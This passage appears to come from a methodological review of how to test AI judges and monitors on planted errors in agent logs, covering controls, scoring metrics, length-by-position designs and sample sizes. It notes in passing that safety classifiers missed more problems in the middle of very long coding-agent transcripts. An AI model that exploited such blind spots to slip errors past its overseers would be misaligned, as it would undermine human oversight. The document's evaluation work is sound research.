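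Shah and colleagues therefore added a control that keeps the old citation but moves the date in the question back to a time when the citation was correct. In a pilot, the control showed that an open model with 32 billion parameters flagged almost every old citation, whatever the date in the question. The four judges in the main test accepted the old citation in nearly all of these controls.

The refund log has the same weakness. If every planted error is a full refund, a judge can get a perfect Δ by flagging all full refunds. Adding clean logs in which a full refund is right because the customer never opened the box would show whether the judge is doing this.

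### Did the error reach the judge?

A judge may miss an error because the error was never in its input. This was by design for the reply-only judge, but it can also happen by accident, as Xia, Lu and colleagues found in *Does the Judge See What the Evaluation Requires?* (November 2026). A program in their pipeline turned stored agent logs into text for the judge. The agents often left the message empty and put the action in a separate field for tool calls, which the program did not copy. As a result, 53 of the 60 steps the judges had to assess were blank.

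The pipeline's own checks didn't reveal the problem. Each text matched its recorded hash, a short code computed from a file's contents, but a matching hash shows only that the file is unchanged. Xia and colleagues restored the missing calls and had the judges read both versions. The errors were natural ones that the benchmark's annotators had labelled. Each of the 30 logs supplied one faulty step and one earlier correct step, and a flag counted only if the judge gave it twice. These are the results for logs that ended at the step in question:

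| Judge | Faulty steps flagged (of 30), calls missing → restored | Correct steps flagged (of 30), calls missing → restored | Difference between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2 → 20 | 0 → 2 | 2 → 18 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 22 → 19 | 15 → 9 | 7 → 10 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 22 → 20 | 23 → 7 | −1 → 13 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 8 → 21 | 7 → 9 | 1 → 12 |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 21 → 19 | 17 → 7 | 4 → 12 |

When a step was blank, Claude Opus 5 usually answered that it could not decide, so restoring the calls raised the number of faulty steps it flagged from 2 to 20. The first figure alone would have made it look like a poor judge. The GPT and Qwen judges flagged many blank steps, both faulty and correct. Restoring the calls slightly lowered their recall but made them much better at separating faulty steps from correct ones. The table is less useful for comparing the models with each other, because their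 prompts and settings also differed.

The omission also distorted Xia and colleagues' comparison of short and long inputs, which tested whether seeing what happened after a step helps a judge assess it. With the calls missing, giving Claude Opus 5 the rest of the log added 15 flags on faulty steps and only 2 on correct ones. This net gain of 13 looked like good evidence that later context helps. With the calls restored, the net gain fell to 2, and its confidence interval included zero.

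Xia and colleagues recommend checking for such faults before running a judge, by passing a message with empty text and one tool call through the program and comparing the output with the source. They also planted 19 faults in their own pipeline, for example by deleting a restored call or changing a file after the last check. Three added controls stopped 18 of them before a stand-in for the judge read anything, and the 19th, an outdated script, never ran.

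An error may reach the judge without the evidence needed to recognise it. Ghafouri varied what her judges could read while telling them each time to look for errors step by step:

| What the judge reads | Δ, errors that leave the answer unchanged | Δ, errors that change the answer | Clean transcripts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task and final answer | −0.01 | 0.00 | 54% |
| Also the tool calls | +0.46 | +0.16 | 39% |
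| Also the tool results | +0.81 | +0.68 | 7% |

When an error changed the answer, the judge could see the altered text even in the first condition, but discrimination there was zero. A judge can't tell a wrong laboratory value from a correct one until it can compare the value with the patient's record. Seeing the tool results also reduced false alarms, which suggests that judges with too little evidence tend to guess that something is wrong.

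Misleading information can also make judges miss an error. Shah and colleagues gave their judges the titles, dates and abstracts of both the old and the new standard, and Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 23 of 24 outdated citations. They then added a line from an incomplete register, which wrongly listed the old standard as still in force. Gemini then caught only one of the 24, and Gemma 4 26B went from catching 13 to catching none. The input still contained the evidence against the citation, but the judges mostly passed the answers without comment.

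### What other scores reward

Experimenters also use scores that require more than a flag, or something other than a flag. Each score favours a different kind of judge.

| Score | What earns credit | What it can conceal |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | Flagging a faulty transcript | Flags on clean transcripts |
| Precision | Flags that turn out to be correct | Missed errors, and its dependence on how common errors are |
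| Paired discrimination | Flagging the faulty transcript but not its parent | A flag for the wrong reason |
| Localisation among detected errors | Naming the right step after flagging | All the errors the judge did not flag |
| Joint correctness | Flagging and naming the right step, sometimes also the right type | Flags on clean transcripts |
| Score gap within a pair | Rating the faulty transcript lower than its parent | Whether the rating is low enough to trigger action |

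Measuring localisation only on detected errors makes cautious judges look better, because the errors they miss are left out. The rules program on Mohammadi's support desk named the right step for every error it found, but it found only two thirds of the errors. Joint correctness avoids this problem by counting undetected errors as failures.

However, a judge that flags everything can still score well on joint correctness. The 8B judge flagged every clean transcript, yet it identified the right step in 74.0% of the faulty ones, compared with 72.3% for the step-checking 14B judge. The 8B judge's lead is partly due to a scoring convention. When the agent stopped early, Mohammadi labelled the last step it had carried out as the error, so a judge that named the missing next step got no credit. Without this error type, the 14B judge leads by 83.6% to 77.6%. The 8B judge could apparently find the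 step that looked worst but could not tell whether the transcript contained an error.

Localisation can also reward guessing if the errors are always in the same places. Two of Mohammadi's six error types always alter the third step. A judge that flagged every transcript and blamed the third step would correctly locate about a third of the errors without reading any of the transcripts.

RankJudge also requires the judge to name the type of error. This tests whether the judge correctly identified what was wrong, but the result depends on how clearly the types differ. The step-checking 14B judge named the wrong type for 74 of the 257 errors it detected. It found all 50 requests for the policy of an invented product but labelled 35 of them as a wrong choice of tool, which is a defensible description of the same mistake. Shah and colleagues use a narrower requirement and credit a judge only if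 it reports that the cited document was replaced. This excludes lucky flags without making the judge choose between overlapping types of error.

If a judge gives marks instead of verdicts, detection can be measured by the gap between its marks for the clean and altered transcripts. A judge that gives the clean refund log 9 out of 10 and the altered one 7 has probably detected something. But if the shop reviews only logs with a mark below 5, the wrong refund still goes through. Tang and colleagues tested judges both by having them mark conversations separately from 1 to 10 and by having them choose the better of two. The two methods ranked the judges similarly but not identically (rank correlation 0.809). Choosing between two conversations tests whether a judge can tell them apart, while separate marks also test whether it applies a consistent standard.

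A related measure, the AUROC, uses a judge's stated confidence to measure how reliably it ranks faulty transcripts as more suspicious than clean ones. It doesn't penalise a judge for flagging too readily if the ranking is right. In Ghafouri's experiment, gpt-oss 120B had a recall of 96% and a false-alarm rate of 14%, while Qwen3 32B had 89% and 5%. gpt-oss 120B did better on recall and Qwen3 32B did better on paired discrimination (0.81 against 0.77), but both had an AUROC of 0.93. The usefulness of the AUROC depends on the stated confidence being accurate. Ghafouri asked for the probability that the agent's action was unsafe, but many judges gave high numbers to transcripts they had just called safe, so she had to realign the numbers with the verdicts.

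A judge's verdict and explanation can also disagree. Ghafouri reviewed 40 cases in which a judge had called a transcript safe. In nine of them, the explanation mentioned that a reported value contradicted the patient's record. Any score based on the verdict counts these nine as misses, although the judge had detected the discrepancy and treated it as unimportant.

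## How can length and position be varied separately?

An experimenter can separate the effects of length and position from each other, and from the difficulty of the task, by inserting the same error at each combination of transcript length and depth.

For the refund log, the experimenter might keep the eight steps together and surround them with error-free work, such as requests from other customers that the same agent handled correctly. At a given length, putting more of this padding before the refund moves the error closer to the end. Lengths of 20, 40 and 80 steps and depths of 25%, 50% and 75% would give nine combinations. Each combination also needs a clean transcript with the same padding in the same places, in which the agent refunds $68.00. The original eight-step log is a poor control for an 80-step copy, because a judge may raise more false alarms on longer logs whether or not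 they contain an error.

Veseli, Chibane and colleagues (2025), in *Positional Biases Shift as Inputs Approach Context Window Limits*, used a grid of this kind to study how models answer questions about a text. They put a short passage at the start, middle or end of an input and filled the rest with irrelevant text. They tested seven input lengths, from 6% to 100% of each model's context window (the most text it can take in at once). Six open models answered true-or-false questions about 400 passages. The models were not looking for errors, but the same design can be used to test judges, with several of the same difficulties.

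### Depth and distance

If s tokens come before the error and e tokens come after it, the transcript is about s + e tokens long and the error's depth is s / (s + e). An experimenter who lengthens the transcript can hold only one of s, e and depth constant. The table shows the three options when a transcript grows from 10,000 to 40,000 tokens.

| Transcript | Tokens before the error | Tokens after the error | Depth |
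|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 tokens | 5,000 | 5,000 | 50% |
| 40,000 tokens, same depth | 20,000 | 20,000 | 50% |
| 40,000 tokens, same distance from the start | 5,000 | 35,000 | 12.5% |
| 40,000 tokens, same distance from the end | 35,000 | 5,000 | 87.5% |

The only exceptions are errors at the very start or end. An error in the first step stays at 0% depth and next to the start however long the transcript is, but its distance from the end still grows with length.

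If a judge does worse at 40,000 tokens than at shorter lengths with the error at the same depth, the cause could be the text before the error, the text after it, or both. Choosing depths that keep one of these amounts fixed helps to tell them apart. With lengths of 10,000, 20,000 and 40,000 tokens, depths of 50%, 25% and 12.5% all put the error 5,000 tokens from the start, so only the text after it grows. Depths of 50%, 75% and 87.5% put it 5,000 tokens from the end, so only the text before it grows. No design can change the total length while keeping both amounts fixed, because the length is their sum.

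Veseli and colleagues found that the effect of position depended on input length. In inputs that filled up to half the context window, models did best when the passage was at the start or end and worst when it was in the middle. In longer inputs, accuracy at the start fell to the level of the middle or below, while accuracy at the end held up. An experimenter who tested position at only one length could therefore conclude that models do well or badly at the start of an input, depending on the length chosen. The result also suggests reporting length as a share of the judge's context window as well as in tokens, since 32,000 tokens fill one model's window and only a quarter of another's. The six models date from early 2025 or before, so the halfway point may not apply to current judges.

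Keeping the eight steps of the refund log together also keeps the distance between the error and the evidence against it the same. Padding between the policy and the refund would increase that distance, so a drop in detection could be due to the distance alone. The effect of distance is worth testing in a separate comparison.

Veseli and colleagues also asked a simpler question that each passage answered outright. Qwen2.5 32B got 82% of the harder questions right when it had answered the simple one correctly, and 38% when it had not. Position mattered much less once a model had answered the simple question correctly. An experimenter could similarly ask the judge how much the agent refunded. If the judge can't answer, it has probably missed the step. If it answers $80.00 and still passes the log, it has read the step but failed to recognise the error.

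### What else changes with length

Padding that looks unlike the original task makes the error easier to find. If the experimenter surrounds the refund log with encyclopedia articles, the judge can skip them and read only eight steps. If the padding consists of other refunds, the judge has to check every one. The two versions may have the same number of tokens, but the second has more decisions that could be wrong and is closer to a real long log. An experimenter needs both kinds of padding to tell whether the extra text or the extra checking causes misses.

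Repeating existing steps is an easy way to lengthen a log, but it creates two problems. Copies of the faulty step would put the error in several places at once, and Veseli and colleagues left out repeated passages for this reason. Copies of sound steps can also be errors. In *AgentProcessBench* (2026), a benchmark that labels each step of an agent's run, redundant attempts count against the agent. A judge could therefore reasonably flag a supposedly clean log in which the agent looks up the same order nine times.

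Tasks that produce longer transcripts are usually also harder. *AgentProcessBench* found that judges were worse at finding the first error in the longest quarter of its transcripts, but it did not control for task difficulty. *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (2026) raises the same objection to studies of position that rely on task scores, because difficulty and input length both affect those scores. Padding a transcript avoids most of this problem because the task and error stay the same.

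Localisation gets harder as transcripts get longer, even if the judge doesn't get worse. A judge that guesses has a one in eight chance of naming the right step in an eight-step transcript, and a one in 80 chance in an 80-step transcript. Experimenters should report the score for guessing at each length, or ask the judge which tenth of the transcript contains the error instead of which step.

Some programs silently truncate inputs that are too long. If a pipeline keeps only the last 32,000 tokens of a 50,000-token log, the judge never receives any error in the first 36% of the log, so it seems to be very poor at detecting early errors. This resembles the missing tool calls that Xia and colleagues discovered, except that it affects only long transcripts. Comparing the number of tokens sent with the number the model received would reveal the truncation.

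A judge can also run out of tokens before it finishes. *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo, 2026) studies a metric that credits a solution to a maths problem only if its answer is correct and a judge approves the reasoning. One of the judges, Gemma 4 26B, hit its token limit on 33 to 54% of its judgments of solutions by Qwen3.5 models, usually before giving a verdict. Unfinished judgments cannot count as approvals, so they can lower scores. On solutions that the models wrote in thinking mode, using this judge lowered the scores by 5.7 percentage points, and unfinished judgments could account for up to 93% of that drop. Long transcripts probably require more reasoning from a judge, so unfinished judgments may become more common as length increases. Experimenters should count them separately in each cell.

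An early error has more steps after it, and any of them may expose it. *SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) studied this by planting false tool results in 1,191 runs of agents that handle customer requests for a shop and an airline. In one type of false result, the airline's system reports that it has changed a booking when it has not. An agent that looks at the booking again will see the old flight.

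The same planted fault led to different transcripts. GPT-5.6 Luna read the unchanged booking before it first used the false report in all 29 of its runs. GPT-5.6 Terra read it only afterwards in 20 of 25 runs, and DeepSeek V4 Pro never read it in 30 runs. When He and colleagues repeated the same case with the same agent, the timing changed in 11 of 89 groups of runs. After they removed wording in the tools that cued the agent to read the booking back, the agent did so in 18 of 115 runs, down from 61.

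He and colleagues then tested automated judges on 120 of the faulty runs. The judges had to say whether the agent had relied on the false information. One of them, an adapted version of the diagnostic tool AgentRx, had these results:

| When evidence against the false result appeared | Recall | Exact step found |
|---|---|---|
| Before the agent first used the information | 93% | 61% |
| After the agent first used it | 90% | 48% |
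| Never | 9% | 9% |

The runs in the three rows also differ in the agent and the type of fault, so He and colleagues treat such comparisons as descriptive. Still, the drop to 9% would be expected if the judge depended on visible contradictions, because without one the transcript contains little evidence that the result is false. The judge also flagged 16 of 30 runs in which the agent received a false result but did not rely on it, and 8 of 39 clean runs.

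If an agent continues the run after each planted error, early errors will have more chances than late ones to produce a contradiction or spread into later steps, which can distort comparisons between positions. The experimenter can keep the following steps the same in every cell of the length-by-position grid, or record whether a later step contradicts the error, repeats it or does neither, and compare positions only within those groups.

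When a judge chooses between two transcripts, it may simply favour the longer one. *BabelJudge* includes a test that adds repeated, useless steps to the end of a correct transcript and measures how often the judge prefers the padded version. It has no results for transcripts yet, only for a similar test on written answers. In that test, a 7-billion-parameter judge preferred the padded answer in 7.5% of comparisons in English, 17.5% in Arabic and Swahili, and 25% in Hindi. Each figure comes from 40 comparisons based on ten answers, so the ranking of languages is uncertain.

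*BabelJudge* lowers a judge's reliability score for favouring length only if the judge prefers the padded version more than half the time, which happened in none of the four languages. A much weaker preference could still distort an experiment, because some planted errors change a transcript's length. Deleting a laboratory check makes the faulty copy shorter, so a judge that favours length would choose the clean parent without detecting the missing check. Adding an invented tool call makes the faulty copy longer, so the same preference would favour the faulty copy. Making both transcripts in a pair the same length removes this effect.

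### How false alarms accumulate

A judge has more opportunities to raise a false alarm in a longer transcript. If it wrongly flags each clean step 1% of the time, independently of the others, its false-alarm rate on a clean transcript of n steps is

1 − 0.99ⁿ.

This gives about 10% for 10 steps and 63% for 100 steps. The extra flags also raise recall, because a faulty transcript counts as detected even if the judge objected to a sound step. Suppose the judge flags the faulty step itself with probability h. Recall is then

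1 − (1 − h) × 0.99ⁿ⁻¹.

| Steps | Chance of flagging the faulty step | Recall | False-alarm rate | Paired discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 80% | 82% | 10% | 0.72 |
| 100 | 80% | 93% | 63% | 0.29 |
| 100 | 60% | 85% | 63% | 0.22 |

In the last row, the judge is worse at recognising the faulty step than it is on the short transcript, yet its recall is higher. An experimenter who reported only recall would conclude that longer transcripts help the judge.

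Paired discrimination falls, as it should, but the cause can't be identified from this score alone. The judge recognises the faulty step equally often in the first two rows, yet the score drops from 0.72 to 0.29 because in the second row the judge already flags most of the clean parent transcripts. This leaves few pairs in which the planted error can change the verdict. Dividing paired discrimination by the share of clean transcripts that the judge passes corrects for this. It gives 0.80 in the first two rows and 0.60 in the third, close to the true chances of flagging the faulty step. The correction assumes that the flags are independent, so asking the judge which step is wrong is a useful check.

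Assuming that false alarms at different steps are independent is a strong assumption for a judge that reads the whole transcript and gives one verdict. Some judges may flag errors more cautiously in longer logs, and others may flag long logs more readily, so each length needs its own clean transcripts. Results from short logs are little help in estimating false alarms on long ones. If the clean logs that Mohammadi's step-checking judge read had six steps and false alarms accumulated at a constant rate, the 3.6% upper limit on its false-alarm rate would become about 46% at 100 steps.

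### How many trials a cell needs

A grid divides the available transcripts among many cells, and small cells give very uncertain results. The Wilson interval, a standard way to express the uncertainty in a proportion p from n trials, runs between

[p + z²/(2n) ± z √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n),

where z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. If a judge finds the error in 4 of 5 trials, the interval runs from about 38% to 96%. With 16 of 20, it runs from about 58% to 92%. Both cells would show 80% on a chart, and neither result rules out a true rate of 60% or 90%.

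Comparing two cells takes many more trials. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between true rates of 80% and 70%, at the usual 5% significance level, an experimenter needs roughly

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.3) / 0.1² ≈ 290

independent trials in each cell. A grid of five lengths and five depths would require 7,250 faulty transcripts and as many clean ones. Mohammadi's 300 faulty transcripts would leave only 12 per cell in such a grid. The grid also contains 300 possible pairs of cells, so even if length and depth had no effect, about 15 pairs would differ significantly by chance. The experimenter should choose the important comparisons beforehand.

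Pairing, which means using the same errors in both cells, reduces the number of trials needed. The analysis can ignore errors that the judge found in both cells or missed in both, and compare only those on which its verdict changed. Suppose the judge finds 14% of the errors only in the short transcript and 4% only in the long one. The difference is again 10 points, but about 140 errors, each placed in both cells, are now enough. Taşaltı and colleagues used this approach to compare original and altered versions of 720 maths solutions. For one judge, which accepted 93% of each set, the paired analysis limited the difference to 1.5 points in either direction. Treating the versions as unrelated samples would have given a margin of about 2.6 points.

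To measure the average effect of length, experimenters can also pool all the depths at each length, so that five cells of 60 trials become one group of 300. Pooling hides any effect of position that changes with length, like the one Veseli and colleagues found. A statistical model that includes length, depth and their interaction can use all the cells at once and test whether the effect of position changes with length.

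Pooled trials may not be independent. If the same 60 errors appear at all five depths, the 300 readings come from only 60 errors, and an unusually obvious error will raise the score in every cell. Asking a judge about the same transcript five times adds even less information. He and colleagues faced a similar problem with related cases and calculated some intervals by resampling whole clusters. For one estimate, based on 18 runs from ten clusters, their interval is 0% to 57%. A Wilson interval that treated the runs as independent would be about 13% to 51%.

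### Grouping errors by position

Some experimenters vary where the errors lie without building a grid. *Conformal Agent Error Attribution* (Feng, Sui and colleagues, 2026) does this for failed runs by teams of agents. Its method returns a set of steps that should contain the decisive error at least 80% of the time. A model first scores each step for how likely it is to be the error. The researchers then use runs where they know the answer to find the cutoff that would have kept the true error in the set in 80% of cases, and apply that cutoff to new runs. The method is more useful when it can rule out more steps while keeping this guarantee.

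To create errors in agents' work on school maths problems, Feng and colleagues picked a step at random and restarted the agents there with an instruction to make a certain kind of mistake. They kept the runs that failed and sampled from them to make three sets, with errors concentrated in the first, middle or final third of the run. The table shows the percentage of steps ruled out for two agent systems, DyLAN and MACNET, in that order.

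| How steps are ruled out | Model that scores the steps | Early errors | Middle errors | Late errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each step on its own score | GPT-4o mini | 21 / 24 | 18 / 15 | 16 / 17 |
| Each step on its own score | Fine-tuned Qwen3 1.7B | 78 / 82 | 66 / 75 | 34 / 63 |
| Removing steps from the end | GPT-4o mini | 64 / 71 | 43 / 45 | 20 / 20 |
| Removing steps from the end | Fine-tuned Qwen3 1.7B | 65 / 63 | 44 / 33 | 20 / 10 |
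| Removing steps from the start | GPT-4o mini | 10 / 24 | 31 / 47 | 53 / 60 |
| Removing steps from the start | Fine-tuned Qwen3 1.7B | 9 / 10 | 31 / 35 | 52 / 60 |

Removing steps from the end works well when errors are early, and removing them from the start works well when errors are late. Both methods work mainly because of where the errors usually are, so their success depends very little on the judges' ability. GPT-4o mini did about as well with these methods as the fine-tuned model, although on a combined set of maths problems it named the right step in 11.0% of runs, slightly less than the 11.8% expected from guessing, while the fine-tuned model did so in 73.1%. Feng and colleagues recommend choosing the method to fit the errors. In Who&When, the collection of natural failures, errors tend to come early.

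The rows that score each step separately are more informative about the judge. The fine-tuned model ruled out far fewer steps when errors were late, especially in the DyLAN runs, where the share fell from 78% to 34%. Position could explain this, but the three sets also contain different runs and errors. Feng and colleagues kept only failed runs, and agents have more time to correct an early mistake, so the early errors that remain may be more serious. The models scored steps in runs already known to have failed, so the experiment measures localisation but not the detection rate. It is also a weak test of length, because the test runs averaged only 8.5 steps.

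*Latent Veracity Inference for Identifying Errors in Stepwise Reasoning* (2025) groups errors similarly in chains of logical statements. The researchers reversed correct statements in the first half of a chain, in the second half or throughout, and report that their error-finding method was robust to the change. Like the three sets of maths runs, this checks whether a method depends on a particular arrangement of errors, but it does not test the same error at different positions.

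Taşaltı and colleagues kept their errors in nearly the same position. They changed one number in each of 720 correct maths solutions, always between 40% and 70% of the way through, so that a judge could not find the error by checking only the first or last step. This is a sensible precaution in a study of whether judges check reasoning at all, but it means the effect of position can't be measured. They also made versions with a wrong final answer, changing either the answer alone or the correct value wherever it appeared in the solution. The table shows how often each judge accepted the solutions.

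| Version of the solution | DeepSeek V4-Flash | Qwen3.6 35B | DeepSeek-R1 distilled to 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 93% | 98% | 90% |
| One wrong number at 40–70% | 93% | 98% | 92% |
| Wrong final answer only | 18% | 34% | 71% |
| Same wrong answer throughout | 25% | 54% | 62% |

Judges caught errors at the end more often than errors in the middle, but this may not be due mainly to position, because the errors also differ in kind. A wrong final answer contradicts the reasoning before it, and the two larger judges were more likely to accept it when the same wrong number also appeared in the reasoning. For those judges, agreement between the reasoning and the answer seems to explain the results better than position does.

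Spreading the wrong numbers over more depths might not have helped, because the judges accepted solutions with a wrong number about as often as unaltered ones. With almost no errors detected, position had little detection to affect. A judge that finds the error wherever it is placed also can't show an effect of position. A small pilot can show whether the judge finds the planted errors only some of the time, which is the range where a grid can reveal an effect.

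## How does detection change when length and position are controlled?

Models usually find fewer planted errors as the surrounding text gets longer, and many do worst when the error is near the middle. Most of the evidence comes from code and single long answers, and from models released in 2024. Few experiments have varied both length and position in dialogues or agent logs.

### Syntax errors in Python code

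*Bug in the Code Stack* uses an early grid of this kind. Lee and colleagues ran each of its 30 combinations of length and depth five times per model. For six of the 11 models, the table shows how often each named both the right line and the right type of bug, averaged over the depths.

| Model | 500 tokens | 1,000 | 2,000 | 4,000 | 8,000 | 16,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82% | 91% | 79% | 84% | 78% | 74% |
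| GPT-4 Turbo | 86% | 82% | 78% | 74% | 70% | 66% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84% | 84% | 79% | 72% | 61% | 46% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 84% | 73% | 67% | 50% | 23% | 18% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 62% | 60% | 50% | 47% | 43% | 46% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 54% | 43% | 43% | 29% | 13% | 6% |

GPT-3.5 Turbo almost stopped finding bugs, while GPT-4o's detection rate fell by only eight percentage points. A drop that small could be chance, because each length had only 25 trials, five at each of five depths. The count of 25 may also be wrong, because 25 trials can only produce multiples of 4%, and most of the published figures are not.

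For GPT-4o, the type of bug mattered more than the length of the code. It found 93% of missing colons but only 18% of missing quotation marks. The program chose one of seven types at random for each trial, so a cell of five trials could not include them all. A cell with two or three missing quotation marks would look hard whatever its length and depth.

The effect of position is difficult to establish, and Lee and colleagues give no averages by depth to support the dip they report near the middle. The effect of length is more convincing, because it appears in all 11 models and is large for several. A missing colon is also wrong whatever else the file contains, so adding code didn't move the bug further from the evidence needed to detect it. Padding a log, by contrast, could move a wrong refund further from the evidence that it is wrong.

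### Errors in a single long answer

*Long-form RewardBench* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test on reward models, the judges that supply rewards in training. The test compared generative reward models, which write their verdicts as text like the judges described so far, with classifiers, which have an extra output layer that turns the text they read into a single number.

The researchers built the test in four steps:

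1. They picked 100 instructions at random from their benchmark, leaving out mathematical reasoning because an inserted error would disrupt the argument.
2. Gemini 2.5 answered each instruction at eight lengths, from 1,000 to 8,000 tokens.
3. They inserted an error into each answer. It was either a false statement that GPT-4o wrote to suit the surrounding text, or a harmful phrase from a fixed list.
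4. They put a similar but correct or harmless passage at the same place in a second copy. The reward model should prefer this copy.

Because both copies contain an inserted passage, neither an interruption in the text nor a difference in length gives the faulty one away.

The number of insertions grew with length, from one in a 1,000-token answer to eight in an 8,000-token answer. The total of 7,200 pairs suggests that each insertion produced its own pair, with one error per answer, because 100 instructions, two kinds of error and 36 combinations of length and position (1 + 2 + … + 8) make exactly 7,200. Huang and colleagues write that the density of inserted material stays constant, which could also mean that the longest answers contained eight errors at once. If each insertion did produce its own pair, each combination of length and position would then have 100 pairs for each kind of error.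 An accuracy of 80% over 100 pairs has a 95% interval of about 71% to 87%, much narrower than five trials would allow.

Huang and colleagues tested one generative model and one classifier, and published their accuracies as heat maps. The generative model, an August 2024 version of GPT-4o, did relatively well on answers of 1,000 to 2,000 tokens and generally got worse as answers got longer. It was more accurate on errors at the beginning or end than on those in the middle. The accuracy of the classifier, Skywork's 8-billion-parameter reward model, varied less with length and was highest for errors near the end.

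They attribute GPT-4o's pattern to the "lost in the middle" effect, a weakness already known from other tasks with long inputs. They suggest that the classifier's pattern comes from its training. Classifiers learn from pairs of texts that begin with the same instruction and differ only in the response, so they may learn to focus on the later part of the input. This would explain why a classifier attends more to the response than to the instruction. It explains less clearly why a classifier would favour the end of the response, since the two responses in a pair can differ from their first sentence. Another possible cause is that classifiers of this type usually calculate the score from the model's internal state at the last token. The experiment did not test either explanation.

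A further experiment suggests that the effect of length on generative models depends partly on their training. Huang and colleagues divided 30,000 training pairs into four groups by length and trained reward models on each group. Generative models tended to do better on the benchmark after training on longer texts, while classifiers' scores hardly changed.

The needle test is limited evidence about length. Gemini wrote a separate answer for each length, so the answers differ in content as well as length. GPT-4o also wrote new false statements to fit each place, and some may have been easier to spot than others. The harmful phrases came from a fixed list, so they are more comparable. GPT-4o may also have had an advantage in judging false statements it wrote itself, as some models did with their own dialogues in RankJudge. Both reward models date from 2024, and the texts are single answers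 of at most 8,000 tokens, with no tool calls or second speaker.

### The middle of long inputs

The phrase "lost in the middle" comes from a 2023 paper by Nelson Liu and colleagues. They asked models questions about a collection of documents and found that the models used information less when it was in the middle than when it was at the beginning or end. Later work shows that the effect depends strongly on the model and on what surrounds the information.

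*Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses a test called *Context Rot Evaluation* to vary length, position and padding together. The test places a school maths problem in the middle or at the end of an input of about 8,000, 32,000 or 64,000 tokens. The padding is other maths problems with worked solutions, the same problems without solutions, or unrelated prose. Each of nine models received 50 problems for each combination of length, position and padding. The table compares older and newer models from four developers and shows accuracy with the problem at the end, then in the middle.

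| Model family | Older model, solved problems, 64,000 tokens | Newer model, solved problems, 64,000 tokens | Newer model, unsolved problems, 8,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo | 96% → 8% | 100% → 68% | 100% → 44% |
| GLM | 90% → 56% | 96% → 98% | 100% → 64% |
| DeepSeek | 98% → 98% | 100% → 96% | 100% → 68% |
| Kimi | 98% → 92% | 94% → 96% | 98% → 78% |

Three of the four newer models did about as well in the middle as at the end when the padding was solved problems, but all four did much worse in the middle when the problems were unsolved, even in the shortest inputs. The older MiMo model fell to 8% among solved problems but showed no drop when the padding was unrelated prose.

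Many of the wrong answers were correct answers to other problems. Among the five older models, 76% of the errors on problems in the middle matched the answer to a problem in the padding, compared with 22% for problems at the end. Some matches are coincidences because many answers are small whole numbers, but the difference suggests that models often confused the problem they had to solve with its neighbours. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that with unsolved problems, this confusion may explain the apparent effect of position.

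These tests put the task itself in the middle of the input, whereas a judge's instructions are normally outside the transcript and only the error is buried in it. The drops in the table are therefore not estimates of how many errors a judge would miss. The comparison between kinds of padding is more useful, because a log full of similar refunds may confuse a judge in a way that unrelated text does not.

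Current models also differ in simple retrieval. *Not All Needles Are Found* (2026) placed facts at various depths in inputs of various lengths. Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.2 retrieved them almost perfectly everywhere, but GPT-5 mini's accuracy fell to about 80% for facts halfway through the input. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the largest drop, and it drew the right logical inference from facts in the middle only about half the time.

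*TrajAudit* (2026), a study of failed runs by coding agents, found that judges were least accurate on natural errors in the first fifth of a run, so judges of agent logs do not always do worst in the middle.

### Few grids use dialogues or agent logs

Researchers who tested safety classifiers on coding-agent transcripts in 2026 found that the classifiers missed more in very long transcripts, especially in the middle. Beyond that, there are few results from experiments that put the same error at several depths in dialogues or agent logs of several lengths. Similar experiments usually leave out one part of this design. In Feng and colleagues' maths runs, for example, each error appeared in only one position.

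The closest experiment on agent conversations tests the agents instead of judges. *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (2026) put 12 models through a scripted session in which they debugged a web application. At one of six points between turn 5 and turn 25, the user asked for a long report that tested eight of the agent's rules at once. The conversation had three versions, and the plan called for 30 trials per model at each point in each version. That would make 6,480 trials, but the experiment ran 4,416.

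One version replaces the cloud-computing material with 20 neutral messages that total the same number of tokens. If an agent breaks more rules with the cloud material than with the neutral messages, content must matter as well as length. The same control would work for judges. An experimenter could take a conversation in which the agent kept all eight rules, plant a violation at each of the six points, and use both kinds of padding.

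The missing experiments matter because a judge's error rates can depend on the transcripts it reads, so rates measured on one agent may not apply to another (*Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, 2026). If one agent finishes a task in 10 steps and another takes 60, the same judge could miss more of the second agent's errors, making that agent look more reliable than it is. The paper lists a preregistered test of transcript length with live judges as the next step, with the hypotheses and analysis fixed before the results are known.

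### Why a judge might miss an error in a longer log

A judge might find the $80.00 refund in the eight-step log but miss it after the experimenter pads the log to 80 steps. This could happen for at least four reasons, and each needs a different test.

| Possible reason | Test | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| The judge does not retrieve the faulty step | Ask what the agent refunded | The judge gives the wrong amount or cannot answer |
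| The judge sees the error, but it counts for little in the overall score | Ask whether the refund was correct | The judge says no, yet gives the whole log a good score |
| The judge needs more evidence before it flags a long log | Compare clean logs of 8 and 80 steps | False alarms fall along with recall |
| Other oddities compete with the error | Ask for every problem in the log, and vary how odd the padding is | The judge blames another step, and odd padding causes more misses than plain padding |

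#### The judge does not retrieve the step

The bug test is good evidence that searching alone can become harder. Lee and colleagues told the models that the code contained a bug and required an answer, so caution about flagging cannot explain the falling accuracy. They had also used a program to remove code samples with syntax errors, so there should have been no other syntax bugs to report. The models gave no overall score, so the bug could not have been diluted in one. Most likely, accuracy fell because the models failed to find or recognise the bug, at least for models from 2024.

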